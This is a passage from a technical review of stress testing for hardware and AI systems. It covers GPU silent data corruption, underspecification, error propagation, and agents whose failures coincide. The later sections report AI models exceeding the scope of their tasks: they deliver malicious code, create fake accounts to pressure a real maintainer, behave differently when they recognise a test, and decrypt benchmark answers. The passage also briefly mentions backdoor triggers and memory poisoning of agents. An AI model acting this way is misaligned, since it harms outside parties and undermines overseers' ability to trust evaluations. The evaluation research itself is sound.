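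Injecting faults during training can show how long the damage lasts, which is hard to do with beams. *TrainSDC* (2026) followed language models after injected faults. Faults in the part of the network that compares words with one another tended to leave lasting damage. Faults in several other parts caused larger jumps in the training error, but these faded sooner. An alarm that responds only to large jumps could therefore miss some of the most harmful faults.

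### Faulty chips in service

Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when a chip returns a wrong result without any alarm. Particle strikes are one cause, but defective chips seem to be the bigger problem in data centres. Meta (2025) puts SDC at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical rate of one per million for bit flips from soft errors. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that most earlier research studied transient faults, while evidence from real training runs points to permanent or marginal defects.

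*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 37 interruptions from numerical errors or silent corruption during a training job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta. Engineers traced all of them to seven servers, whereas random particle strikes would have hit nearly 37 different ones. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to values above ten million. A beam test of a healthy chip can't predict failures like these, however accurately its results are scaled to normal operating conditions.

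Silent corruption accounted for 5.5% of the interruptions in that job. Hardware caused 78% overall, led by GPU memory at 23%. Reports from several fleets give broadly similar rates of interruption. The last column of the table scales each rate to 100,000 GPUs, and the second row assumes eight GPUs per server:

| Training fleet | Interruptions per 1,000 GPUs per day | Time between interruptions on 100,000 GPUs |
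|---|---|---|
| Meta, 16,000 GPUs, 2024 | 0.5 | 30 minutes |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs, 2026 | 0.3 | 50 minutes |
| 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, 2026 | 0.6 | 23 minutes |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs, 2026 | 0.8 | 18 minutes |

The first row uses Lockwood's figure of 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days for the Llama 3 run. The third uses the 17 failures in 55 days that *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports, which are too few to give a precise rate. Salpekar and colleagues report the 18 minutes directly. Failures at that interval are nearly three times as frequent as their own smaller job would suggest, so engineers can't assume that the rate per GPU is the same in different fleets. If each recovery took ten minutes, a cluster that failed every 18 minutes would spend only 44% of its time training.

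Even the lowest of these rates is about 12,000 FIT per GPU, roughly 240 times Xilinx's stricter HTOL limit. The comparison is loose because the chips differ and many interruptions don't destroy any hardware, but it shows that HTOL tests cover only a small share of a fleet's interruptions. Memory, cables, storage and software also cause interruptions, and Meta attributed only 7% to faulty computation in the GPU.

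### Finding the bad chips

Manufacturers use HASS to catch defective units before they ship. Data-centre operators need to screen again, because some defects appear later. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 GPUs at ByteDance that had silently corrupted results. Tests before deployment found only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared around a year into service.

The researchers attribute the late cases to aging. Error rates usually rose once a GPU had started to fail, which supports this explanation. But the date of detection is only a rough guide to when a fault began, because a GPU that makes mistakes very rarely could be defective from the first day and go unnoticed for a year.

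Meta screens its machines in several ways. A program called Fleetscanner runs dedicated tests when a server is out of service for maintenance, and takes 45 to 60 days to cover the whole fleet. Ripple runs tests lasting from milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. Hardware Sentinel looks for processor cores on which ordinary programs crash suspiciously often, without running any tests. Meta reports that it outperforms the test-based methods by 41%.

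Watching ordinary work also worked better than stress testing at ByteDance, where standard stress tests, such as repeatedly multiplying large matrices, missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. The faults depended on the exact operation, number format and input values. Four GPUs that failed at matrix multiplication all gave correct results in both 16-bit formats, so a test in those formats would have missed them. Temperature readings and ECC counts also looked normal.

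Zheng and colleagues replay the training steps that went wrong, with the same model and data, on two groups of GPUs. They first fix the order of the calculations and make every random choice in training, such as the order of the data, repeat exactly. Results from healthy groups must then match bit for bit, so any difference points to a faulty chip. The system has handled 40 incidents. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues similarly run identical training on individual servers and compare the saved results. Unlike a HASS, which relies on harsher conditions, these screens work by repeating the right workload.

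Operators can also act on a machine's failure history. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) found that machines with a past failure were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so the team kept them out of large training runs. The team reduced the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by targeting recurring faults.

Replay is still slow when a fault is rare. Some of the defective GPUs at ByteDance gave a wrong result on every replay, while others did so as rarely as once in 100 million. If a fault shows up once in 10,000 replays, an engineer needs about 30,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding such a GPU with the older method of repeated software replay would take nearly three times as much computing as the whole training run.

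## Which latent failures does stress bring out, and which does it miss?

An ordinary accuracy test uses examples that the developers held back from training. The model sees them one at a time, starts afresh on each and takes as long as it needs, and the tester counts the correct answers. This is convenient, but it leaves several kinds of latent failure out of sight. The table sorts them by what makes them visible:

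| What makes the failure visible | Stress that reveals it | Why an accuracy test misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A thin margin | Noise, load or difficulty, raised in steps | A barely correct answer scores the same as a secure one |
| Accumulation | Long runs or heavier use | Each example starts from a clean state |
| Timing | Heavy load, added delays, tasks run side by side | A late answer still counts as correct |
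| A misleading cue | Inputs in which the cue is missing or wrong | The held-back examples contain the same cue |
| A rare combination of conditions | Several stresses at once | Few or no examples contain the combination |
| An error that spreads between components | Errors injected into an earlier component | Each component gets clean input |

Suppose two image classifiers both recognise a stop sign, one with 51% confidence and the other with 99%. Both answers are scored as correct, but slight blur may change the less confident classifier's answer. Memory leaks are the standard example of faults that build up over time, and data races are the standard example of faults that depend on timing.

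Chan distinguishes stressing a system from detecting its failures, and the distinction matters most for timing failures. *ADPerf* (2025), a study of speed in self-driving software, found that 3-D obstacle detection can be a major bottleneck and that its delays spread to other modules. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in half a second, so a correct detection that arrives half a second late may be useless. A tester who records what the detector found but not when it found it will count that detection as a success under any load.

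Some failures appear only when stresses occur together, so tests have to combine them. Suppose fog affects one drive in 100, a dirty laser scanner affects one in 1,000, and a self-driving car copes with either but not with both. If the two are unrelated, they coincide about once in 100,000 drives, and testing each separately, even at its worst, would not reveal the problem. With 30 conditions, there are 435 pairs, which a simulator can manage, but 27,405 sets of four, so engineers have to choose among the larger combinations using what they know about the system.

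### Equal scores, different models

A misleading cue is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data without being a reason for it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network that diagnosed skin lesions by relying heavily on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The network would do well on held-out photographs from the same source because they would show the same ink.

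In that case, using the cue improves accuracy on the data, so any accurate model trained on them would probably use it. D'Amour and colleagues studied a less obvious problem. The data often allow many models that are equally accurate on held-back examples, only some of which rely on a cue. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce any of these models. Which model it produces may depend on the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and other random choices in training.

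A simple epidemic model shows how this can happen. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the daily rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts determine only this growth rate. It is 0.2 a day both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 0.7 and D is 2, so both versions fit the early counts equally well. But infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first version and less than 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting started.

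If the data forced every model to use a cue, all models trained in the same way should share the resulting weakness. The team therefore trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, confirmed that they scored about equally on held-out data, and measured how much their scores differed under stress. For ImageNet photographs, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, and 30 of BiT, a larger one pretrained on another image collection. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. The corruptions are from ImageNet-C at its highest severity.

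| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

Two copies of ResNet-50 that perform about equally well on clean photographs could score around 15% and 24% on pixelated ones. This gap is far larger than the sampling error, which is only about 0.2 points with 50,000 pictures. A copy's score on clean pictures hardly predicted its score on corrupted ones, and its score on one corruption hardly predicted its score on another. There were too few copies to rule out a modest correlation, but a strong one would have been visible.

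The larger model had the same problem. Its copies varied less on pixelated pictures but more on altered contrast, even though they shared the first stage of training.

The team found a similar pattern in language. They trained BERT, an early language model, five times from scratch and adapted each version to several tasks 20 times, changing only the random seeds. One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The stress test used sentences whose wording settled the answer, but in which the usual gender of people in a profession could sway a model. The correlation between a model's preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. Earlier research on different types of system had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type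 of system.

The timing of blood tests can be such a cue for a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital patients' records. Staff usually order the relevant test in the morning and order extra ones for patients who worry them, so the timing partly reflects what staff already suspect. The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, using five random seeds for each of three network types. These versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on held-back records. The researchers then shifted the time of day in the records and, in a harsher test, also removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis.

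Performance fell and differed more between versions, especially when the researchers made both changes at once. Two versions that differed only in their random seed each changed many decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on ordinary records, so developers could apparently remove that cue without losing accuracy, though they would see no reason to from the ordinary score alone.

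The evidence from medical images is more mixed. Ten versions of a model that detects eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Ten versions of a skin-condition model showed variation that chance didn't easily explain on only one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03). With four comparisons, a result that strong would turn up by chance about one time in nine.

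A stress-test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested. Copying a program produces identical units, which helped the Apache experiment, but retraining a model is more like manufacturing a new unit to the same design. If a developer stress-tests one model but releases a version retrained with the same recipe, the released model is untested. Pan, Hong and Xie go further in their 2026 review, saying that engineers should retest the affected parts whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes.

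Later stress tests support the finding that robustness to one stress is a poor predictor of robustness to another. In VLM-RobustBench, light glass blur did far more harm than severe darkening, and Rabanser and colleagues found agents that handled broken tools well but reworded requests poorly. However, those studies compared finished models and did not retrain any with new seeds. Few developers could afford to train a large language model 50 times, so the size of the seed's effect on robustness in current systems is largely unknown.

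### When one module's error becomes another's

Testing components separately misses errors that pass between them. In *Quantifying Error Propagation in Multi-Stage Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Fenglian Pan and colleagues describe a typical chain: a worn camera sensor produces a noisy picture, the detection software misses a pedestrian, and the car fails to brake.

The group's *Reliability modeling for perception systems in autonomous vehicles* (2024) uses a simulated car with two detection modules, one for camera images and the other for 3-D laser scans. A localisation module combines their results to locate each object. Zheng and colleagues report that the researchers injected errors into the detection modules and recorded the errors of all three modules. They ran seven 20-second scenarios. Four had constant clear weather, snow, rain or fog, and the other three had snow,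 rain or fog only in the second half.

The model describes each module by its intensity, which works like a hazard rate for errors that can recur. For module m at time t,

λₘ(t) = λₘ⁰(t) + Σₙ λₘₙ(t).

In words, the current error rate of module m is the rate it would have by itself plus a contribution from every module n on which it depends. In the 2022 version, an earlier module's error raises the later module's rate at once, and the effect then fades:

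λₘₙ(t) = Σⱼ aₙbₙ exp[−bₙ(t − tⱼ)].

The sum is over the times tⱼ of module n's past errors. Each of those errors triggers an average of aₙ errors in module m, and bₙ is how quickly the effect fades.

*A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026), from the same group, applies the equation to artificial data with roughly realistic rates. The localisation module makes 0.5 errors per unit of time by itself. Each of the two detection modules makes 0.2, and each of those errors triggers 0.3 localisation errors on average. The total localisation error rate is therefore 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. An engineer who tested localisation with perfect input would measure 0.5 and miss about a fifth of the errors.

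In the 2024 study, this model beat models that treated the modules as independent. The 2026 study repeated the comparison with longer, 200-second runs and based the injection rates on published results for bad weather. In fog, for example, each detection module received an error with a probability of 0.6. The researchers fitted every model to the first 180 seconds and predicted the last 20. The simpler models did about as well as the new one in steady weather. The new model had a clear advantage only when the bad weather came and went.

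That comparison was somewhat unfair to the simpler models. In the changeable scenarios, the researchers injected errors during 80 of the first 180 seconds but throughout the last 20. A constant-rate model averaged over good and bad weather, so its predictions for a stretch of bad weather were bound to be too low. A simple model that included the weather would have been a stronger baseline. The injection is better evidence that errors spread, because the researchers put the errors directly into the detection modules. In ordinary driving, fog might disturb all three modules at once and make unrelated errors look connected.

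The same problem arises in systems that include people. Pan, Hong and Xie give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current and a technician follows it, although no single part has obviously failed. They also cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation between agents led to more unauthorised actions. In some cases the agents also completed more of their tasks, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have recorded an improvement.

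### Triggers that the test never presents

D'Amour and colleagues say that designing stress tests that cover the possible failures is a major challenge. Adding stress to existing tests often doesn't help, because stress worsens a condition by degrees, while some failures depend on a trigger that is either present or absent. Suppose someone has tampered with a model so that it approves any payment with one particular eight-digit reference. Ten million payments with different random references have a 10% chance of including it. Sending them faster doesn't make any one payment more likely to contain it, and adding typing errors may change the reference so that it no longer works as a trigger. Importance sampling doesn't help either if the sampler never draws that reference.

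Attackers can also plant a trigger after release. Pan, Hong and Xie cite demonstrations in which text hidden in an agent's memory or document store steered its later actions.

Harmful inputs of this kind can exist without an attacker. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple type of network and found that a small shift of the inputs in one direction could triple one network's error while hardly affecting another network with the same accuracy. Their inputs had 80 dimensions, so typically only about 11% of a random shift's length would lie in that direction. A tester could compensate by making the random shifts nine times as long, but shifts that large might harm every network, making this particular weakness hard to distinguish from other failures.

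### Failures that need calm conditions

More stress sometimes prevents a failure in software, as it does with the voids in integrated circuits. Suppose a database closes any connection that stays idle for eight hours, and a booking program doesn't check whether its connection is still open. The program fails on the first booking after a quiet night. A load test keeps the connection busy, so the failure doesn't appear, and doubling the load makes a long idle period even less likely.

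Predictions from a heavy-load test would be badly wrong for a program that breaks only on quiet nights, because an engineer who assumed that a lighter load means fewer failures would expect the fewest on those nights. The right test is a long run under light load, which saves no time unless the engineer can speed up the system's clock. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would likewise fail only in ordinary use.

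### Slow change after release

The stress test of the kidney model showed that the model's predictions depended partly on when staff order blood tests. It could not show whether or when a hospital would change its routine. Testing a larger shift would measure the dependence more fully, but it would not make the timing of a real change easier to predict.

Use-rate acceleration doesn't help either, because the records come from 2011 to 2015 and every prediction would concern the patients and routines of those years. Pan, Hong and Xie therefore treat test evidence as valid for only a limited time, and recommend monitoring a system after release for changes in its inputs or results.

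### Harms that arise from many users together

Some harms arise only when many people act on a system's answers. A navigation app may correctly tell each driver that a side street is the fastest route and still cause a traffic jam when thousands of drivers take it. Asking one copy of the app for routes more often, or in worse weather, won't reveal this problem because it doesn't put more cars on the street. The tester would have to simulate the drivers and their effect on one another.

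Shared mistakes can also do more harm than scattered ones. Pan, Hong and Xie cite 2026 experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates gave the wrong rate of joint failure. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 5% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three reject one good applicant in 8,000. If they all use the same model and it judges each applicant the same way every time, all three reject one in 20. Testing that model on a million more applications would measure the 5% more precisely but wouldn't show whether the employers share their mistakes, because each employer's rate is 5% in both cases.

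## When do results under stress hold in ordinary use?

A hardware engineer can use failures in an oven to predict failures on a desk only if certain assumptions hold, such as that heat causes the same failures that customers would eventually see. Most of these assumptions have a counterpart for learned systems. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes assessment testing, which is used to predict reliability, from debug testing, which is used to find faults. A broken assumption usually harms assessment testing more than debug testing, though some broken assumptions ruin both.

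### Artificial damage and natural change

Noise and blur are useful stresses for an image classifier if they expose the weaknesses that also cause its mistakes on ordinary photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, checked this with 204 classifiers and 213 test conditions. Some conditions used pictures altered with noise, blur, simulated fog or adversarial changes, and others used unaltered photographs from a new source. For one of the unaltered sets, ImageNetV2, researchers repeated the original ImageNet test set's collection process as closely as they could. Classifiers still do worse on it than on the original, although people do about equally well on both.

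A more accurate classifier tends to do better on every test, so the team had to separate robustness from general accuracy. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% on new photographs and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate, but it loses far more. The team fitted a line that predicts accuracy on the new photographs from ordinary accuracy, using only models without special robustness training. A model's effective robustness is the number of points by which it beats that prediction:

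ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is ordinary accuracy, acc₂ is accuracy on the new photographs, and β(acc₁) is the line's prediction.

The correlation between robustness to artificial corruptions and robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial changes, the correlation was −0.05. If the same weakness caused failures on both the corrupted images and ImageNetV2's new photographs, models that withstood the corruptions should have coped better with the photographs, but mostly they did not. A low correlation doesn't identify the cause of any particular mistake.

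No single artificial test predicted every kind of natural change. Tests with brightness changes and Gaussian blur were among the better predictors of how models performed on new collections of photographs, but training a model on brightened or blurred pictures did not make it substantially more robust to those collections. Training on more varied data helped most often, but only slightly. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

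Some gains under stress do carry over. Models trained to resist adversarial changes were also steadier across neighbouring video frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one collection. But the training lowered accuracy so much that the ResNet-50 versions ended up 8.5 points worse on those frames than without it. Training on heavily distorted pictures did better, with an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects released by Hendrycks and colleagues. Distortion and painting both change an object's surface but keep its outline, which may be why the benefit carried over.

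The classifiers date from 2020 or earlier, so the exact correlations may not apply to current models. The warning against assuming a shared mechanism still seems right. A tester should show that performance under blur correlates with performance under natural change for her kind of model before using one as a substitute for the other.

A stress can also be fitted too closely to one model. Hendrycks and colleagues built another test, ImageNet-A, from photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. The photographs were hard partly because of how the researchers chose them, so an error rate on them is a poor forecast for any other model.

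Fog tests are still useful to a developer whose cameras sometimes face fog. To predict mistakes in ordinary use, Dong and colleagues combine evidence of robustness with the operational profile. They estimate the chance of a mistake in each small region of possible inputs and weight it by how often real inputs fall there.

### When accuracy falls along a line

The Arrhenius law lets an engineer calculate the effect of a temperature she never tested. The closest thing to a law for learned systems comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, who trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy on shifted data, meaning data from a different source or under different conditions. For many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a line:

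Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy).

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. This stretches the scale near 100%, where small gains in accuracy are hard to achieve. The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNetV2, 98.4% on satellite images from later years, and 99.0% on small images with added fog. Neural networks and much older methods followed the same line. Training for longer or on more data moved a model along it.

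Even a perfect line does not give a constant acceleration factor. Suppose a is −0.5 and b is 1:

| Error rate on familiar data | Error rate on shifted data | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | 30.9% | 1.9 |
| 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 4.8 |

An engineer who measured a factor of 1.9 on an old model and applied it to a much better one would overestimate the new model's error rate in ordinary use. Reusing the line would give her a better estimate.

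The line also differs from a stress–life relationship, which follows one product as the stress changes. Miller and colleagues held the shift fixed and changed the model, so their line can forecast a new model's accuracy in the same fog, but not any model's accuracy in thicker fog. Fitting the line also requires correct labels for the shifted data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reduces the need for labels by using how often pairs of models give the same answer, which a tester can count without them.

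Accuracy on familiar data can be a poor predictor of accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a hospital not in the training data, where staining and imaging differed. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. Adding Gaussian noise to small images also broke the linear relationship between the two accuracies. For photographs from wildlife cameras, the line explained 88% of the variation among models pretrained on ImageNet but only 54% among those trained from scratch.

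Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that when the training data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features, models that do better on familiar data can do worse on shifted data. An engineer who relied on the usual positive correlation would then choose the wrong model.

Miller and colleagues fitted their line to models that ranged from poor to excellent. A line can fit that whole range well and still be of little help in choosing between models with nearly equal scores. Their line is therefore consistent with the results for the 50 copies of ResNet-50, which scored alike on clean photographs but differently on pixelated ones.

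Life testing also relies on the assumption that stress changes how soon failures occur but not the shape of the failure-time distribution. This holds almost automatically for a model that has the same small chance of failing on every independent call. It is less likely to hold for a chatbot under pressure, because the effect of an abrupt message on the hazard changed as conversations went on.

### From the simulator to the track

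Results from simulated crashes matter only if real cars would behave similarly. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California. In their scenario, a self-driving car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, pauses partway and then walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping, and how long the pause lasted. They called a run unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which allows for the length of the bonnet.

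About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The team picked seven cases and ran them a total of 23 times on the track with a real car and a dummy. Two of the seven had been unsafe in simulation, and five of their eight track runs (62.5%) were also unsafe, including one collision. The other five had been safe in simulation, and 14 of their 15 track runs (93.3%) were safe.

These percentages come from very few runs. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 24% to 91% for the first figure and 68% to almost 100% for the second. Repeating the same case also provides little information about other cases.

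The two kinds of error have very different consequences. When the simulator gives a false alarm, engineers waste track time. Eight people needed half a day to set up this scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. Engineers may also redesign something that worked, as in Nelson's example of the television transformer. When the simulator misses a danger, the car may hit somebody. The one miss here was a near collision, with a distance of 1.94 metres on the track compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

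Misses also matter more for a predicted failure rate, because the simulator called so many cases safe. If the track rates applied to all 1,294 cases, about 16 of the 26 that looked unsafe would be unsafe, and so would about 85 of the 1,268 that looked safe. The figure of 85 is surely too high, because the team chose three of the five safe cases it tested on the track for being close to failures, and the miss came from one of those three. But the other two safe cases had only five runs between them, and five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

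The gap came partly from GPS errors, which could shift the car's starting point, and from a person having to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. When the team reran the simulation with the measured timings, the simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator modeled a slight slope poorly. Five simulations with identical settings also gave different results. Fremont and colleagues conclude that the simulator was good enough for choosing track tests but not for guaranteeing safety.

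Matching outcomes don't establish that the causes match, either. In one unsafe run of a test case, the car failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second and hit it. In another run of the same case, the car detected the dummy but wavered between yielding and overtaking. Fixing only the detection would have left the other fault in place.

### A thousand copies of one model

Light bulbs from one factory differ slightly, so testing a thousand of them shows how much they vary. Copies of a language model, however, have the same weights, so they tend to succeed or fail together when given the same task.

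If ρ is the correlation between the copies' failures on a task, n copies provide as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. When ρ is 0.5, a thousand copies are worth about two. Giving the copies a thousand different tasks is much better, because the tester then has a thousand samples of the work the model will do. She still has only one model, so any weakness she finds is present in every copy that customers use.

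*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured shared failures directly. It ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another, and scored the results with fixed rules instead of a model. When both agents used the same model, each failed about 38% of the time. Both failed on 36.3% of the tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. When at least one agent failed, both failed 90% of the time.

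A designer who counts on the second agent as a backup would therefore underestimate the chance of a joint failure by a factor of 2.5. If the system needs both agents to succeed, the designer would instead underestimate the chance of success. Both succeeded on about 60% of the tasks, whereas multiplying their separate success rates predicts 38%.

The overlap has causes other than shared weights. The second agent received the first one's output, so a bad handoff could ruin its work, and some tasks were harder than others. The comparison with mixed pairs is therefore more informative. With models from two different companies, both agents failed on 79% of the tasks where at least one did. For this pair, the odds of one agent failing were about 107 times as high when the other failed, compared with about 780 times as high for identical models.

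Using a different model helped but fell far short of independence. Choosing the second model from a different company made no clear further difference, although the experiment had only one same-company pair and one cross-company pair. The replacement models also differed in ability, so Bhardwaj and colleagues can't separate the benefit of a different model from the effect of a stronger or weaker one.

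An engineer who assumes nothing about how agents' failures overlap often can't guarantee any minimum reliability for the whole system. If four agents each succeed 75% of the time, each might fail on a different quarter of the tasks, so all four would never succeed together. Measuring how often groups of agents succeed together can give a stronger guarantee. In one four-agent system, adding these measurements raised the guaranteed minimum reliability from 25% to 41%. Fitting a standard formula for the overlap can be worse than using no formula. In a simulation where the formula was subtly wrong, lower bounds that should have held 95% of the time held in 36% of trials with 250 tasks and 1% of trials with 2,000.

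Different tasks, by contrast, were almost independent in these experiments. Accounting for the largest dependence from one task to the next would widen the confidence intervals by only about 7%.

### When the system changes after the test

A life test can be void once a supplier changes its solder, and developers change AI systems far more often. Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, show how much one version can differ from the next. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a set of 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, which the task did not permit.

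Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The rate rose across OpenAI's models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. A forecast for any of these models based on its predecessor would have been badly wrong.

It is useful to record why a model stopped as well as the rates. When GPT-5.5 stopped, its written reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of carrying out the attack, rather than harm or a lack of permission. Its 0% rate therefore gave little assurance about a more capable successor, or even about GPT-5.5 in a setting with fewer obstacles. All the models also ran with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so the rates do not describe the products customers use.

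Smaller changes can matter too. A new system prompt or tool changes some of the wording in the input on every call, and rewording alone greatly changed Phi-4's estimated risk of a harmful answer. Pan and colleagues also apply their advice on retesting to agents that change their own settings or weights as they work. They would treat each lasting change as a repair with its own version number.

How much testing to repeat after a change is a matter of judgement. A developer who replaces a date-lookup tool can reasonably keep her evidence about image recognition if the two don't interact. Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that upgrading a model invalidates their guarantees, but they don't estimate how quickly a guarantee loses value as conditions drift.

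### When the system reacts to the test

Unlike a chip in a test oven, a language model can behave differently because it is being tested. The test reaches the model as text, which may contain signs of a test. Recognizing these signs can make the model behave better or worse, which makes the results harder to interpret.

In July 2026, while AISI was testing Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity challenge with internet access, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs. In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise.

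If that mistaken belief caused the attack, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test to the summary of earlier work the model was using, then let it continue. After about four additions, the model usually answered correctly when asked directly whether the attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

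The belief therefore did not fully explain the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever conclusion let it finish the task, and they advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour because of a model's statements that it is in a simulation. The advice seems right, although the replays were also simulations and the model could have detected this. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays for that reason. In 89% of that model's runs on the 100 challenges, its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet.

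The opposite bias arises when a model recognises that its conduct is being tested and behaves better as a result. The possibility of being tested appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of the challenges, and much more often in the reasoning of later Anthropic models. The fall from 60% to 0.3% could therefore reflect better training, better recognition of tests, or both. AISI's evidence can't establish which, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

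Recognition of tests is becoming more common. Anthropic's own audit found that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these figures don't show how much awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months.

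The best evidence on the direction of the bias comes from *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. Correct and false descriptions of the purpose moved its success rate in opposite directions.

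Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes two earlier findings that models behave differently depending on how they interpret a test. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, awareness of being tested made models less likely to act covertly. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking contest. A model that mistakes a safety test for a contest may therefore break rules it would follow in ordinary use.

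*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which one added line cut the rate at which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. The line stated that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. It barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. The Fable 5.2 result seems at first to conflict with the OpenAI result, but the line mentions behaviour, so it also hints at the test's purpose. peralice calls the work tentative, and it used a single environment and a line chosen because it seemed especially telling.

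Tests of ability can also be invalid if the model recognises them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted the benchmark's answers. A correct answer obtained that way is not evidence that the model can find information on the web.

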